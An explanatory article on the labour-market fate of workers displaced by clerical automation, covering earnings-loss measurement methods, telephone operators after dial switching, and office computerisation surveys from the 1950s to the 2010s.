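# What happened to workers displaced by earlier clerical and white-collar automation

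## Job displacement and how its cost is measured

Job displacement is the loss of a job because the work disappears, as when an employer closes an office, cuts a department or gives a task to a machine. Office and counter workers have faced this prospect repeatedly over the past century, as machines took over connecting telephone calls, keeping accounts, typing letters, handing out cash and collecting tolls.

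The dial telephone was an early case of clerical automation. It let callers make their own connections, which operators had previously made by plugging wires into a switchboard. Mechanical switching dates from 1889, but AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, installed its first dial telephones only in November 1919 and replaced its last manual exchange in June 1978, according to Feigenbaum and Gross's *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (2021). Over half of the US network switched to dial between 1920 and 1940, according to their *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024).

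Computers reached large offices in the 1950s and took over payroll, billing and record-keeping. Word processors, which store text so that a typist can correct a page without retyping it, spread in the 1970s. In the 1980s, personal computers shifted much of the typing to people who had once dictated. The first cash machine opened at a bank in north London in 1967. Electronic tolls, which charge a passing car through a tag on its windscreen or a photograph of its number plate, date from the late 1980s, and online banking dates from the 1990s. These machines mostly took over routine work, such as filing, typing or sorting, which follows explicit rules and is therefore easier to program. Routine work could still require skill, and copy typists needed long practice to become fast.

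### Who counts as displaced

A displaced worker is someone who loses a job because the work disappears, not through their own conduct or choice. A clerk who is fired for lateness or resigns for a better offer is not displaced.

The official American definition is close to this. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2026) defines displaced workers as employees aged 20 and over who lost or left a job because their plant or company closed or moved, there was too little work for them, or their employer abolished their position or shift. The definition excludes people whose seasonal job ended or whose own business failed. The report is the latest release from a survey that has run every second January since 1984, in which interviewers ask about the previous three calendar years. Most of the bureau's analysis concerns "long-tenured" displaced workers, who had been with the employer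 for at least three years.

None of the three reasons mentions technology. A typist whose employer bought a word processor and a typist whose employer lost its biggest customer could both answer that their position was abolished. The survey therefore counts displaced office workers but doesn't show which of them lost their jobs to a machine. To study automation, researchers have to get evidence of a machine's introduction from another source, such as the date a city's telephone exchange switched to dial, and then link it to the people who worked there.

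### Four ways an occupation shrinks

Layoffs are only one way an occupation shrinks. An employer can also reassign people, such as by moving a bank teller to a job selling loans. It can leave posts empty when people quit or retire. Or it can hire fewer people as it grows, opening new branches with fewer tellers than it once would have needed.

An employer can eliminate many jobs without layoffs by not replacing workers who leave. Suppose an office has 100 typists, and a tenth of them leave each year for their own reasons. If the manager replaces nobody, 90 typists remain after one year and 59 after five, a cut of about two-fifths.

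A fall in the number of jobs does not show what happened to the people who held them. A drop from 100 typists to 59 could involve 41 layoffs or none. Job counts also don't track individuals. A typist who becomes a bookkeeper is counted as a bookkeeper, and one who never works again disappears from the occupational figures. A steady count can also be misleading. If a bank closes ten branches in one region and opens ten in another, many tellers may lose their jobs even though the total number of tellers barely changes.

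The four routes also affect different people. Layoffs and reassignment affect incumbent workers, those already in the occupation or firm when the new technology arrives. Unfilled posts and slower hiring mostly affect later entrants, who would have taken those jobs and now have to start elsewhere. Feigenbaum and Gross studied the two groups separately for telephone operators because the effects on each could differ. Tracing what happened to incumbents requires data on the same people before and after the change.

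### Why earlier pay is the wrong yardstick

Such data make it possible to compare a person's pay before and after a job loss. For example, the Bureau of Labor Statistics looks at displaced workers who are back in full-time employment and publishes the share who earn at least as much as they did in the lost job. This figure is useful, but it does not measure the cost of losing the job, because the worker's pay would have changed even without the job loss.

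Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1992), in *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers*, set the standard that most later studies follow. They measured the earnings loss as the gap between what displaced workers earned and what they would have earned had they not been displaced. When this loss lasts for years, economists call it scarring.

An invented example shows how much the choice of measure matters. A clerk earns $40,000 a year and loses the job on the last day of December. The clerk's pay would have risen by $1,000 a year if the job had continued. Instead, the clerk is out of work for about half of the next year, then takes a lower-paid job, and earnings rise from there. All figures are in thousands of dollars, adjusted for inflation.

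| Year after the loss | Pay had the job continued | Actual pay | Earnings loss | Shortfall from earlier pay of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 20 | 21 | 20 |
| 2 | 42 | 30 | 12 | 10 |
| 3 | 43 | 33 | 10 | 7 |
| 4 | 44 | 35 | 9 | 5 |
| 5 | 45 | 36 | 9 | 4 |
| 6 | 46 | 37 | 9 | 3 |
| 7 | 47 | 38 | 9 | 2 |
| 8 | 48 | 39 | 9 | 1 |
| 9 | 49 | 40 | 9 | 0 |
| 10 | 50 | 41 | 9 | −1 |
| Total | 455 | 349 | 106 | 51 |

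Over ten years the clerk loses 106,000 dollars, or 2.65 times one year's pay in the old job. Measured against the clerk's own earlier pay, the loss is only 51,000 dollars. By that measure the clerk seems to have recovered completely by year 9 and to have come out ahead in year 10, while still earning 18 percent less than the old job would have paid. The size of the error depends on how fast pay would have grown, so it tends to be largest for people with rising careers ahead of them. Using earlier pay can also overstate the loss, as it does for someone who was about to cut their hours before retirement.

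### The standard equation

The trouble is that nobody can observe the second column of that table. Researchers fill it in with the pay of similar people who did not lose their jobs, and a regression does the bookkeeping. Bertheau, Acabbi and colleagues (2022), in *The Unequal Consequences of Job Loss Across Countries*, write it like this:

$$y_{it} = \alpha_i + \lambda_t + \sum_{k=-5}^{5} \gamma_k \mathbf{1}\{t = t^*_i + k\} + \sum_{k=-5}^{5} \theta_k \mathbf{1}\{t = t^*_i + k\} \times \text{Displaced}_i + X'_{it}\beta + r_{it}$$

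The symbols have the following meanings:

- $y_{it}$ is the pay of person $i$ in calendar year $t$.
- $\alpha_i$ is the person effect, which absorbs whatever makes this person's pay permanently higher or lower than other people's.
- $\lambda_t$ is the year effect, which absorbs booms, recessions and anything else that moves everyone's pay in year $t$.
- $t^*_i$ is the year of the job loss. A comparison worker takes the date of the displaced worker they stand in for.
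- $k$ counts years from that date, so $k=-2$ is two years before the loss and $k=3$ three years after it.
- $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is an indicator: it equals 1 when the statement in the braces is true and 0 otherwise.
- $\gamma_k$ is the path of pay around that date that both groups share.
- $\text{Displaced}_i$ equals 1 for displaced workers and 0 for comparison workers.
- $\theta_k$ is the extra change in displaced workers' pay $k$ years from the loss. These are the numbers the whole exercise is for.
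- $X_{it}$ holds other characteristics that change over time (here the square of age), and $\beta$ is their effect.
- $r_{it}$ is whatever remains unexplained.

The model needs a base year, so Bertheau and colleagues set $\theta_{-3}$ to zero. Every other $\theta_k$ is then the change in the gap since three years before the loss. Suppose the clerk from the example and a comparison worker earned the same in the base year, but in year 5 the clerk earns 36,000 dollars and the comparison worker earns 45,000. Leaving aside the adjustment for age, $\theta_5$ is −9,000 dollars. If the clerk had already earned 1,000 dollars less in the base year, $\theta_5$ would be −8,000 dollars, because the person effect removes the standing difference.

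The base year is three years before the job loss, rather than the last year before it, because a firm in trouble often cuts overtime and skips raises well before it lays anyone off. If the base year already includes those cuts, depressed pay counts as normal and the estimated loss is too small. For this reason, Jacobson and colleagues traced pay from five years before the job loss.

How a study treats people who do not work matters just as much. Bertheau and colleagues count a year without work as zero pay. The alternative is to study wages only among those with a job, but Athey, Simon and colleagues (2023), in *The Heterogeneous Earnings Impact of Job Loss Across Workers, Establishments, and Markets*, explain that displaced workers who find a new job differ from those who do not, in ways that also affect their wages. If the least employable never return to work, the average wage of the rest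 can make the losses from displacement look smaller than they are.

The same equation works for outcomes other than pay. If the left-hand side is an indicator for having a job, $\theta_k$ is the change in the chance of being employed. If the left-hand side is a measure of the person's occupation, $\theta_k$ measures occupational downgrading, a move to a lower-paid or less skilled occupation after losing a job. An office manager who becomes a shop assistant has downgraded, even if long hours keep their yearly pay close to its old level.

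### Where the comparison group comes from

Most of these studies use register data, which are government tax, employment and population records that follow the same people over many years. Registers are large and do not depend on anyone's memory, but they usually do not show why a person left a job, so researchers infer the reason from what happened to the employer. Jacobson and colleagues separate out the workers in their Pennsylvania records who had left firms more than 30 percent below their late-1970s peak size. Bertheau and colleagues require the workplace to shrink by at least 30 percent in the year of the job loss, and they exclude cases in which more than 20 percent of the staff move together to another firm, since that is probably a merger or outsourcing. Athey and colleagues use only Swedish workplaces that closed or lost at least 90 percent of their staff.

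These rules are sensible for studying job loss in general, but they fit office automation rather badly. A company that computerises its typing pool and leaves its other departments alone may never shrink by close to 30 percent, in which case its typists are not counted as displaced.

In a matched comparison, researchers compare affected workers with similar unaffected ones, without randomly assigning who is affected. Bertheau and colleagues sort workers by year, sex and industry, then estimate each person's probability of displacement from their earlier pay, age, time with the employer and the employer's size. They pair each displaced worker with the unaffected worker whose probability is closest. Athey and colleagues choose three comparison workers for each displaced one and match on a much longer list of characteristics, including schooling, family circumstances and local unemployment.

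These estimates depend on the assumption that, without the job loss, the pay of the two groups would have moved in parallel. Nobody can check that for the years after the loss, but the years before it offer a partial test. If a gap was already opening four or five years before the loss, the groups were probably on different paths anyway. The main worry is that managers lay off their weaker performers, in which case some of the later gap would have appeared regardless. Studying closures helps with this problem because all the workers lose their jobs. Jacobson and colleagues also estimated a version that gives each worker their own rate of pay growth.

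Estimates of earnings losses also depend on how secure the comparison workers' jobs are. Krolikowski (2016), in *Choosing a Control Group for Displaced Workers*, shows this with a hypothetical economy. Workers earn 10 in each period they work and nothing in each period they don't. Every worker has a 15 percent chance of losing their job in each period, and those who lose one can work again at full pay in the next, so job loss does no lasting harm. Yet when workers who have lost a job for the first time are compared with workers who never have, displacement appears to lower earnings by 1.5 per period permanently. The displaced workers still face the ordinary risk of job loss and so average 8.5 in later periods, while the comparison workers average 10 because they were selected for never having lost a job. Krolikowski recommends comparing people displaced in a given year with people not displaced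 in that year, regardless of what happens to either group in other years.

Jacobson and colleagues had deliberately chosen the stricter standard, measuring losses against a job that the worker could have kept indefinitely. That standard is legitimate, but odd for an occupation that is disappearing. A bank teller who loses a job while every bank is installing machines might have lost it three years later anyway. Comparing that teller with tellers who are still employed measures the cost of losing the job now rather than later, but leaves out any harm the machines do to the tellers who stay, such as smaller raises. Comparing the teller with similar people in an occupation the machines have not affected includes that harm, but the match is less exact. Two careful studies of the same technology can therefore report quite different losses without either being wrong.

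A randomised trial, in which chance decides who is offered a programme, would avoid most of these difficulties because the two groups would differ only by luck. Employers do not choose whom to lay off at random, so estimates of the cost of displacement depend on matched comparisons and their assumptions. Retraining can be tested with a randomised trial, because an agency with more applicants than places can allocate the places by lottery.

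## Linked census records: telephone operators replaced by dial switching

Dial telephones automated one well-defined task, one town at a time, on dates that local newspapers reported. This makes them an unusually good case for studying what happened to the operators. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross compared what individual operators were doing ten years apart, and also studied the young women who reached working age after most of the operators' jobs had gone.

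In 1920 operators made up about 2 percent of the US female workforce, and operating was the fifth most common occupation for women aged 16 to 20. They earned about as much as typists. About nine in ten operators were white women born in the United States, and AT&T hired no Black operators until after 1940. Most operators were under 26 and did not stay long, though a minority made a career of the job. Turnover was as high as 40 percent a year, according to company memos.

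### From switchboard to dial

Connecting a call usually took two operators, as Feigenbaum and Gross describe in their paper on AT&T's slow automation. An "A" operator watched for a light signaling a waiting caller and asked for the number. Sometimes she could make the connection herself, but more often she passed the call to a "B" operator, who rang the other telephone and completed the circuit. The "A" operator also timed the call and wrote the billing ticket. At busy times an "A" operator handled 200 to 300 calls an hour and a "B" operator 800 to 1,000.

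Each turn of a telephone's dial sent electrical pulses to the exchange, where they moved a series of switches until the circuit was complete. The change from manual to dial service was called a cutover. A telephone company spent two or three years preparing for it, then technicians cut the wires to the switchboards and connected the new machines within minutes. The company still needed operators for long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies, and it preferred experienced women for this work.

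### Following women through a change of name

AT&T kept no complete list of cutovers to dial. Feigenbaum and Gross pieced one together from a company document and more than 26,000 newspaper pages, and found 688 cities that had switched by the 1940 census. Their main analysis excludes cities with more than 100,000 people in 1920, because those converted one neighbourhood at a time. That leaves roughly 2,850 smaller places, 261 of which had switched by 1940.

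Larger cities generally switched earlier, so the researchers had to allow for city size. Apart from size, the timing could be rather arbitrary. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles away, did not switch until March 1939.

Finding the same woman in two censuses was harder. Researchers normally link census records by name, birthplace and year of birth, which fails for most women of this period because they changed their surname when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross instead used FamilySearch, a public website where people build family trees and attach historical documents to each relative. If someone had attached both the 1920 and 1930 census entries to a woman's page, the researchers could link her records even if her surname had changed.

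The researchers started with 157,293 operators from the 1920 and 1930 censuses and traced 27,473 of them, about 17 percent, to the next census. This sample isn't random, since women with many descendants are more likely to appear on a family tree, so the researchers gave extra weight to the kinds of women who were harder to trace. More reassuringly, operators in cities with a cutover were as likely to be traced as operators elsewhere.

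### The comparison

For each operator, the researchers looked for other working women in the same census district, an area of about 1,000 residents. These women had to be within five years of her age and match her on race, marital status, whether they had children, and whether they and their parents were born in the United States. About three-quarters of the operators had at least one match the researchers could also trace.

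The regression then combines two comparisons:

$$Y_{i}^{t+10} = \beta_1(\text{Operator}_i \times \text{Cutover}_{ct}) + \beta_2\,\text{Operator}_i + \delta_{ct} + X_i'\varphi + \varepsilon_i$$

- $Y_i^{t+10}$ is the outcome for woman $i$ ten years after the first census, such as whether she is working.
- $\text{Operator}_i$ equals 1 if she was an operator in the first census and 0 if she is a matched neighbour.
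- $\text{Cutover}_{ct}$ equals 1 if her city $c$ switched to dial during the decade that began in year $t$.
- $\beta_2$ is the usual gap between operators and their neighbours in cities that did not switch.
- $\beta_1$ is how much that gap changed in cities that did. This is the effect of the dial.
- $\delta_{ct}$ absorbs whatever affected all working women in that city and decade.
- $X_i$ holds her age, race, birthplace and marital status at the start, with effects $\varphi$, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the unexplained remainder.

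A stricter version compares each operator only with her matched neighbours. In both versions, a local factory closure should not distort the result much, because it would affect the neighbours too. If operators everywhere tended to leave work sooner than other women, $\beta_2$ would capture that difference.

Linked census records don't capture what happened in the ten years between censuses, so a woman who spent three years out of work and then found a job counts as working.

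### Incumbent operators ten years later

The table gives the stricter estimates. An asterisk marks figures that are not statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

| Effect of a cutover on operators, ten years on | All ages | 16–20 at start | 21–25 at start | 26 or over at start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still an operator in the telephone industry (percentage points) | −8.1 | −5.0 | −8.3 | −12.0 |
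| Working at all (points) | −3.6 | −2.8* | −3.2* | −7.5 |
| Married, if single at start (points) | −0.1* | +0.7* | −2.0* | +6.3* |
| Same occupation and industry, if working (points) | −10.7 | −12.6 | −15.6 | −8.5* |
| In a lower-paid occupation, if working (points) | +10.1 | +6.2* | +18.6 | +6.1* |

In cities without a cutover, operators were 24 percentage points more likely than their neighbours to be telephone-company operators ten years later. A cutover reduced that gap by 8 points, or about a third. Dial switching replaced most local operators, but most of these women would have left the switchboard within ten years anyway, which limited how much a cutover could reduce the gap.

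The averages in the other rows also include many women who had married or changed jobs before the machines arrived, so the effect on a woman who lost her job to the dial must have been larger. Among those aged 26 or over, a cutover reduced the number still working as operators by 12 in every 100 and the number working at all by 7.5 in every 100. If the cutover affected only women who would otherwise have stayed operators, around six in ten of the older women it displaced were not working at the next census. The less strict version of the regression puts that share at just under half. These figures are rough, but they are far worse than the 3.6-point average suggests.

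For younger women, the estimated fall in employment is about 3 percentage points, which is not clearly distinguishable from zero. This is weak evidence of harm, but it does not show that there was no harm.

Operators who kept working were about 11 percentage points less likely to be in the same occupation and industry as before. Such changes were common, however, and only 28 percent of all the working women in the sample had not changed either. Migration also rose after a cutover, whether Feigenbaum and Gross measured it by distance or by a change of city, labour market or state. The increases were modest, some were imprecise, and they were mostly among women who had been over 20 at the start.

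Many operators moved to switchboards in office buildings and others left to become wives or mothers, but mostly not because of dial switching. ETHW's *Telephone Operators*, an article on an engineering-history wiki, gives a more reassuring account based on these moves. Private switchboards employed about 41,000 operators in 1940, up from fewer than 6,000 in 1920. Yet operators in cities that switched to dial were hardly more likely to end up at one than operators elsewhere. Other jobs in the telephone industry absorbed only about one extra woman in every 100.

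About 71 percent of the women who started out single had married ten years later. A cutover to dial made no detectable difference to whether younger single women married. Older single operators may have become somewhat more likely to marry, but that estimate is borderline.

### A survey from the time

Ethel Best of the Women's Bureau, part of the US Department of Labor, had asked displaced operators directly. Her report, *The Change from Manual to Dial Operation in the Telephone Industry* (1933), drew on surveys in two cities that are also in the census study. *Answering the Call of Automation* summarises the results for 78 women a year after they lost their jobs:

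| Situation a year later | Women |
|---|---|
| Back with the telephone company, some in other cities | 18 |
| Shops | 10 |
| Clerical jobs | 8 |
| Private switchboards | 7 |
| Factories | 4 |
| Other work, including waitressing, nursing and beauty parlours | 4 |
| None of these | 27 |

About two-thirds of the operators, 51 in all, had work, and 33 of them had found it outside the telephone company. Many had been unemployed between jobs, and many were earning less than before. Telephone companies had asked local businesses to help find openings for them.

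Best's survey is tiny and has no comparison group, so it cannot show how many of the 27 would have stopped working anyway. But it covers the first year and the women's pay, which the census misses. It also counts only women who lost their jobs, without averaging in those who had already left.

### Reading the occupation scores

Best's finding of lower pay is the hardest to confirm with the linked records, because the census did not ask people what they earned until 1940. Feigenbaum and Gross therefore used an occupation score, which is the median earnings of women in a person's occupation in 1940.

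Ten years later, operators from cities without a cutover who were still working had scores about 8 log points (roughly 8 percent) above their matched neighbours. In cities with a cutover, the operators' lead was 5.6 log points smaller, which leaves about 2.4. Dial switching therefore removed most of the operators' advantage over similar women, but on average they did not fall behind.

Feigenbaum and Gross make a stronger claim, that the scores of operators exposed to a cutover fell 5 percent while those of operators elsewhere rose 8 percent. The regression does not quite support this, because it compares scores at the end of the decade, not changes over it. The 8 is a gap between operators and their neighbours, and the 5.6 is how much a cutover narrowed that gap.

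A separate estimate compares each woman's occupation with her own earlier one, so it is better evidence of occupational downgrading. The researchers ranked occupations by pay and divided them into ten groups. Operators who had been through a cutover were about 10 percentage points more likely to have moved to a lower group. Across the whole sample, 22 percent of working women had done so.

None of these figures measures lost earnings. Every operator has the same score regardless of experience, so an experienced operator who became a typist on a beginner's wage would show almost no change. The scores also leave out everyone who had stopped working, and stopping work accounted for most of the visible harm to older operators.

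### Young women who came later

After a city switched to dial, its number of young operators immediately fell by 50 to 80 percent. The jobs that remained went increasingly to older women. The share of the telephone industry's operators who were white, American-born women aged 16 to 25 fell from about 69 percent in 1920 to 28 percent in 1940.

In this part of the study, the researchers compared successive groups of white, American-born women aged 16 to 25 rather than following individuals. They looked at women in the same city before and after it switched to dial, and compared them with their counterparts in cities that had not switched. The share working as operators fell by 0.66 percentage points. The share working at all was effectively unchanged, rising by 0.03 points. School attendance and marriage did not change either.

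The estimate's standard error, a measure of its uncertainty, is 0.43 points. If none of the lost jobs had been replaced, employment would have fallen by 0.66 points, and the estimate is only about 1.6 standard errors from that figure. This is decent evidence that other work made up for the loss, but it falls slightly short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Among young women with jobs, the share working as operators fell by 1.5 percentage points. The share in restaurant work rose by 0.8 points, and the share in secretarial work, which here includes typing and stenography, rose by 0.5. If the share lost by operators had spread across other occupations in proportion to their size, restaurant work would have gained less than 0.1 points and secretarial work about 0.2.

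Later entrants were still as likely to have a job, but some of the replacement jobs were worse. Women aged 21 to 25 moved into secretarial and restaurant work in similar numbers, and their average occupation score barely changed. Those aged 16 to 20 lost a fairly well-paid way to start work. Their clear gain was in restaurant jobs, and their average score fell by about 2 percent.

The stable employment rate doesn't show that incumbent operators were unharmed, because operators were only about 1 percent of women aged 16 to 25 in these cities. If 4 in 100 operators stopped working, the age group's employment rate would fall by about 0.05 percentage points, far too little for this method to detect.

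Feigenbaum and Gross attribute the contrast to what each group had already invested in training. Older operators had spent years learning skills that one employer used for one job, while girls still at school when dial switching arrived could learn typing instead.

### Why other jobs grew

The researchers favor an explanation from the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who argue that when automation frees a group of workers, employers find new uses for them. For example, a doctor who had been unable to compete with the telephone company for staff might now hire a stenographer to take notes on patients.

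*Answering the Call of Automation* tests this mainly by looking for signs of the alternatives:

- **Lower wages.** Employers might have hired more young women because they had become cheaper. Wages in the 1940 census show no clear drop after recent cutovers, but the test is weak and cannot exclude a change of 10 percent in either direction.
- **Pushing others out.** Young white women might have taken jobs from other groups. Their share of the growing occupations did not rise.
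- **Jobs created by the dial.** The new equipment needed technicians, but nearly all were men. Young women's employment in other telephone-industry jobs did not grow.
- **Higher productivity.** Better telephone service might have helped other businesses expand. But telephone charges usually went up after a cutover, and dialling saved less than an hour and a half a year per business telephone.
- **Other inventions.** Electricity or motor vehicles might have reached the same cities at the same time. The numbers of electricians, mechanics and truck drivers did not change around cutovers.

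There is also some direct evidence that employers were finding new uses for secretaries. Most of the growth in secretarial work came from local industries that had employed no such workers up to 1900. Restaurant work gained more jobs but did not show this pattern. Waitresses work in so few industries that the test might miss new uses for them, or restaurants may have wanted more waitresses for the same work. The explanation is therefore plausible for the office jobs but largely untested for the rest.

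The adjustment was also weaker in cities that depended heavily on manufacturing, perhaps because factories there mostly employed men and had less use for young women in offices. In the cities where the Great Depression began most severely, employment of young women did fall after the switch to dial, and it fell more where the slump was worse. New uses for workers seem to depend on employers being able to hire.

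### Why AT&T took so long

AT&T installed its first dial telephones thirty years after Almon Strowger invented a mechanical switch, and took almost sixty more to complete the change to dial service. Strowger offered his system to the Bell companies, AT&T's group, but they did not reply, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond. The early delay was partly because Bell managers valued the flexibility of human operators and disliked making customers do the dialling.

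The early machines also did not save money. AT&T tested automatic equipment from the early 1900s, but the equipment did not match operators on speed and accuracy until the late 1910s. In 1917 the company's engineers began recommending it for large cities, where they expected it to cut the number of operators by 70 to 80 percent.

Feigenbaum and Gross argue that the deeper obstacle was how many other activities depended on the operator. Operators timed calls for billing and helped callers who had the wrong number. Customers' telephones had no dials, and in large cities telephone numbers began with the name of an exchange, which callers could not dial until AT&T printed letters beside the digits. AT&T also had to replace handsets and directories, rewire exchanges, teach the public to dial, and get regulators to approve new charges.

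Their model captures this with a formula for the cost of one activity, such as billing:

$$g(i) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha(\gamma_0 + \gamma_i) - \beta\,\mathbf{1}\{\gamma_0 = \gamma_i\}$$

Here $\gamma_0$ is 1 if the company has automated call switching and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma_i$ is defined the same way for activity $i$. Automating either one saves $\alpha/2$. The company saves a further $\beta$ when the two match, either both manual or both automatic.

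Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.2 and $\beta$ is 0.15. The activity costs 0.85 when everything is manual. Automating only the switching raises the cost to 0.90, because the mismatch adds more than the machine saves. Automating both lowers it to 0.65, but the company then has to pay the upfront cost of changing every activity. Automating the switchboard alone loses money whenever $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha/2$.

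AT&T had worked out most of these changes by the 1920s, so they do not explain why the last exchange was not converted until 1978. The Depression and the Second World War slowed installation, but not for long enough to account for the whole delay. Feigenbaum and Gross attribute the rest to the size of local markets. The number of possible connections grows roughly with the square of the number of subscribers, and 45,000 subscribers allow more than a billion. Manual service therefore became disproportionately expensive in big cities, where the machines paid off first. In a small town a few operators could handle the calls, and the company had little to gain from automating until the equipment improved or the town grew.

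The gradual spread of dial switching gave the country decades to adjust, but an individual operator had less time because her town usually switched all at once, after a few years' preparation. The national number of operators could still rise as towns switched. Dial served 60 percent of Bell telephones by 1940, yet according to ETHW, AT&T's operator workforce peaked at more than 350,000 in the late 1940s.

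## Surveys of offices that introduced computers: clerks, typists and secretaries

The Bureau of Labor Statistics sent investigators into workplaces that were introducing the first office computers. Their work gives a closer view than the census records on telephone operators, which show where the operators were every ten years but not what their employers did in between.

Weinberg (1960), in *Adjustments to the Introduction of Office Automation*, reported on 20 private offices that installed large computers, each sold for over $1 million, between 1954 and 1956. The offices belonged to some of the largest American corporations, including seven insurers, and first used the computers for payrolls, customer bills and similar bulk work. All but one already did this work largely on punched-card machines, so few of these clerks went straight from pen and paper to a computer.

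The investigators used personnel records to trace everyone in the departments whose work moved to the computer, from six months before the installation to a year after it. Records from 18 of the offices covered 2,808 people.

| Situation at the end of the 18 months | All staff | Under 45 | 45 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same position | 1,498 (53%) | 1,059 (49%) | 439 (68%) |
| New position in the same department | 552 (20%) | 460 (21%) | 92 (14%) |
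| Moved to another department | 279 (10%) | 218 (10%) | 61 (9%) |
| Moved to the new computer unit | 52 (2%) | 46 (2%) | 6 (1%) |
| Quit | 328 (12%) | 322 (15%) | 6 (1%) |
| Retired or died | 42 | 3 | 39 |
| On leave of absence | 35 | 34 | 1 |
| Discharged | 13 | 13 | 0 |
| Laid off | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Total | 2,808 | 2,164 | 644 |

The offices laid off about 1 person in 300, and nobody aged 45 or over. Demotions were also rare. Of the 2,372 people who stayed and whose grades Weinberg could compare, 740 had moved to a higher grade, 1,599 were in the same grade and 33 had moved to a lower one. Some of those promotions would have happened without a computer, but Weinberg had no comparison group to show how many.

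Even workers moved to a lower grade seldom took an immediate pay cut. One insurer moved a tabulating-machine operator with 23 years' service to a routine clerical job several grades lower, on the same salary, though the operator may have missed later raises the old job would have brought.

### Attrition as a buffer

The affected departments nevertheless shrank by about a quarter. Over the 18 months, 427 people left the company or went on leave and 331 transferred to other departments. These two groups made up 27 percent of the original staff, so managers must have replaced very few of them.

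Managers had plenty of time to arrange this, because the average office took nearly three years to get from its first study of computers to normal operation. During that time most offices cut back hiring. Some covered the gaps with overtime or temporary workers, often married women, so that permanent staff could have those jobs later. When clerks elsewhere in the building quit, displaced workers could take their posts. Most of these posts resembled the old ones and required only brief training. In one company, departments accepted people they didn't particularly need because the president had promised no layoffs.

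The method depended on having young staff. About 15 percent of employees under 45 quit, compared with 1 percent of older employees. If everyone had left at the older group's overall rate, including retirements, the total would have been about 200 instead of 427. The offices would then have had to find places for more than 200 others or lay them off. One insurance company used this difference in turnover by staffing the departments next in line for the computer with young women and men likely to be drafted into the military.

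Much of the harm therefore fell on people who had not yet been hired. Total office employment at 17 of the companies grew by 7 percent between December 1953 and December 1957, while clerical employment across the country grew by about 15 percent. In an office of 4,000, that difference is about 320 jobs. The national figure covers very different employers, so computers may not account for the whole gap, but several offices reported that they had cut hiring and part-time work after installing one.

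Long-serving staff kept their jobs but got fewer of the new opportunities. The 20 offices had 915 people in computer jobs, over 80 percent of them recruited internally, but only 52 came from the departments that had lost work to the computer. The typical programmer was a man aged 25 to 34 with some college education. Of the older staff who stayed, 19 percent had moved up a grade, compared with 35 percent of the younger staff, though many older clerks were probably already near the top of their scale.

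Supervisors were particularly hard to place, because moving one to another department blocked somebody else's promotion. About 5 percent of them ended up in routine clerical or machine work. Weinberg also suspected that employers who already thought older workers were inflexible had become more reluctant to hire or promote them because of computers.

### People and firms outside the surveys

These results come from a boom, and Weinberg did not know whether enough clerks would have quit during a recession to make layoffs unnecessary. One company's experience gives some reason for doubt, because when its business contracted, it laid off some of the people whose work had moved to the computer. Those layoffs are not in the table because they happened at the end of 1958, after the study's follow-up had ended.

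The choice of employers also affects the results, because large corporations in mostly growing industries could offer displaced staff other jobs. Weinberg did not study competitors without computers. If a computerised insurer took customers from a smaller rival, the clerks the rival laid off would not appear in any of these figures, and investigators could not survey the rival if it had closed.

No one tracked what happened to the people who quit, either. Weinberg presumed that many were young women leaving to become housewives, and reported that a few left because they disliked their new positions. Some may have left because they expected to lose their jobs eventually, but the personnel records count everyone who quit as a voluntary departure.

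The bureau then studied government, which Weinberg had left out. *Impact of office automation in the Internal Revenue Service* (Riche and Alliston, 1963) covered the federal tax agency, but it too was limited to the first stages of the changeover.

### The forecasts of the 1980s

*The Past, Present, and Future of Office Work* explains that typewriters created office jobs because each machine needed an operator. A word processor also needed an operator, but it let the same number of typists produce more documents. By the mid-1980s, many people worried that word processors and other office technology would eliminate clerical work on a large scale.

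The National Research Council's *Computer Chips and Paper Clips* (1986) considered this fear exaggerated. In its "most plausible worst case" for the United States between 1982 and 1995, clerical employment would still grow by 2.0 million jobs, or 10.5 percent, while total employment grew by 22.2 percent. Clerical growth would slow to 0.7 percent a year, from 2.3 percent in the previous decade, and the clerical share of all jobs would fall by at most 2 percentage points.

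The panel expected a slowdown instead of a collapse for several reasons. New machines take time to spread, and they often replace less human skill than their designers hope. The panel also expected employers to use much of the gain in productivity to offer new or better services. It warned that the effect on employment could be severe if employers used all of the gain to cut costs.

The panel listed tabulating-machine operators and keypunch operators, who typed data onto punched cards, as already obsolete, and reported substantial declines in stenography and bookkeeping. In the 1950s one of Weinberg's companies had kept 18 routine clerks employed by training them for a week as keypunch operators, an occupation that was gone within three decades.

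The panel expected attrition to protect existing workers and leave fewer openings for newcomers, much as it had in Weinberg's offices. It also observed that women were staying in paid work longer and that their turnover was no higher than men's in similar jobs. Both points suggest that attrition would protect existing workers less than it had in the 1950s, when managers could count on young women to leave.

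In the long run, office work's share of US employment fell by far more than 2 percentage points. Office and administrative support jobs peaked at about 17 percent of employment by 1980 and had returned to their 1950s level, around 12 percent, by 2019, according to NBER's *Computerization's Impacts on Office Jobs and Salaries* (2022). The share fell by about 0.13 points a year, close to the 0.15 a year in the panel's worst case. The comparison is rough because the panel's figures imply a clerical share of about 21 percent in 1982 and so must cover a broader group. Still, the panel seems to have been about right on the pace, but the decline continued long after 1995, when its forecast ended.

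The number of clerical jobs in the US stayed roughly stable between 1980 and 2019, because total employment grew by more than half while the clerical share fell from 17 to 12 percent. Some clerical occupations still lost many jobs. The number of bookkeepers and accounting clerks fell by a third between 1980 and 2018, according to the MIT Sloan School of Management.

### What employers asked of office staff

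The jobs that remained also changed. Dillender and Forsythe (2022), in *Computerization of White Collar Jobs*, studied online job advertisements from 2007 and from 2010 to 2016. When a firm adopted new software for a particular office job, it asked applicants for more skills and added tasks normally done by higher-skilled office staff.

The two economists then compared local labour markets. Firms may buy more software and hire more people simply because their area is thriving, so the economists used national adoption to predict each area's software use. They found that a one-standard-deviation increase in office software use, a typical difference between areas, reduced employment in office-support occupations by about 1 percentage point and raised the pay of college graduates in those occupations by over 3 percent.

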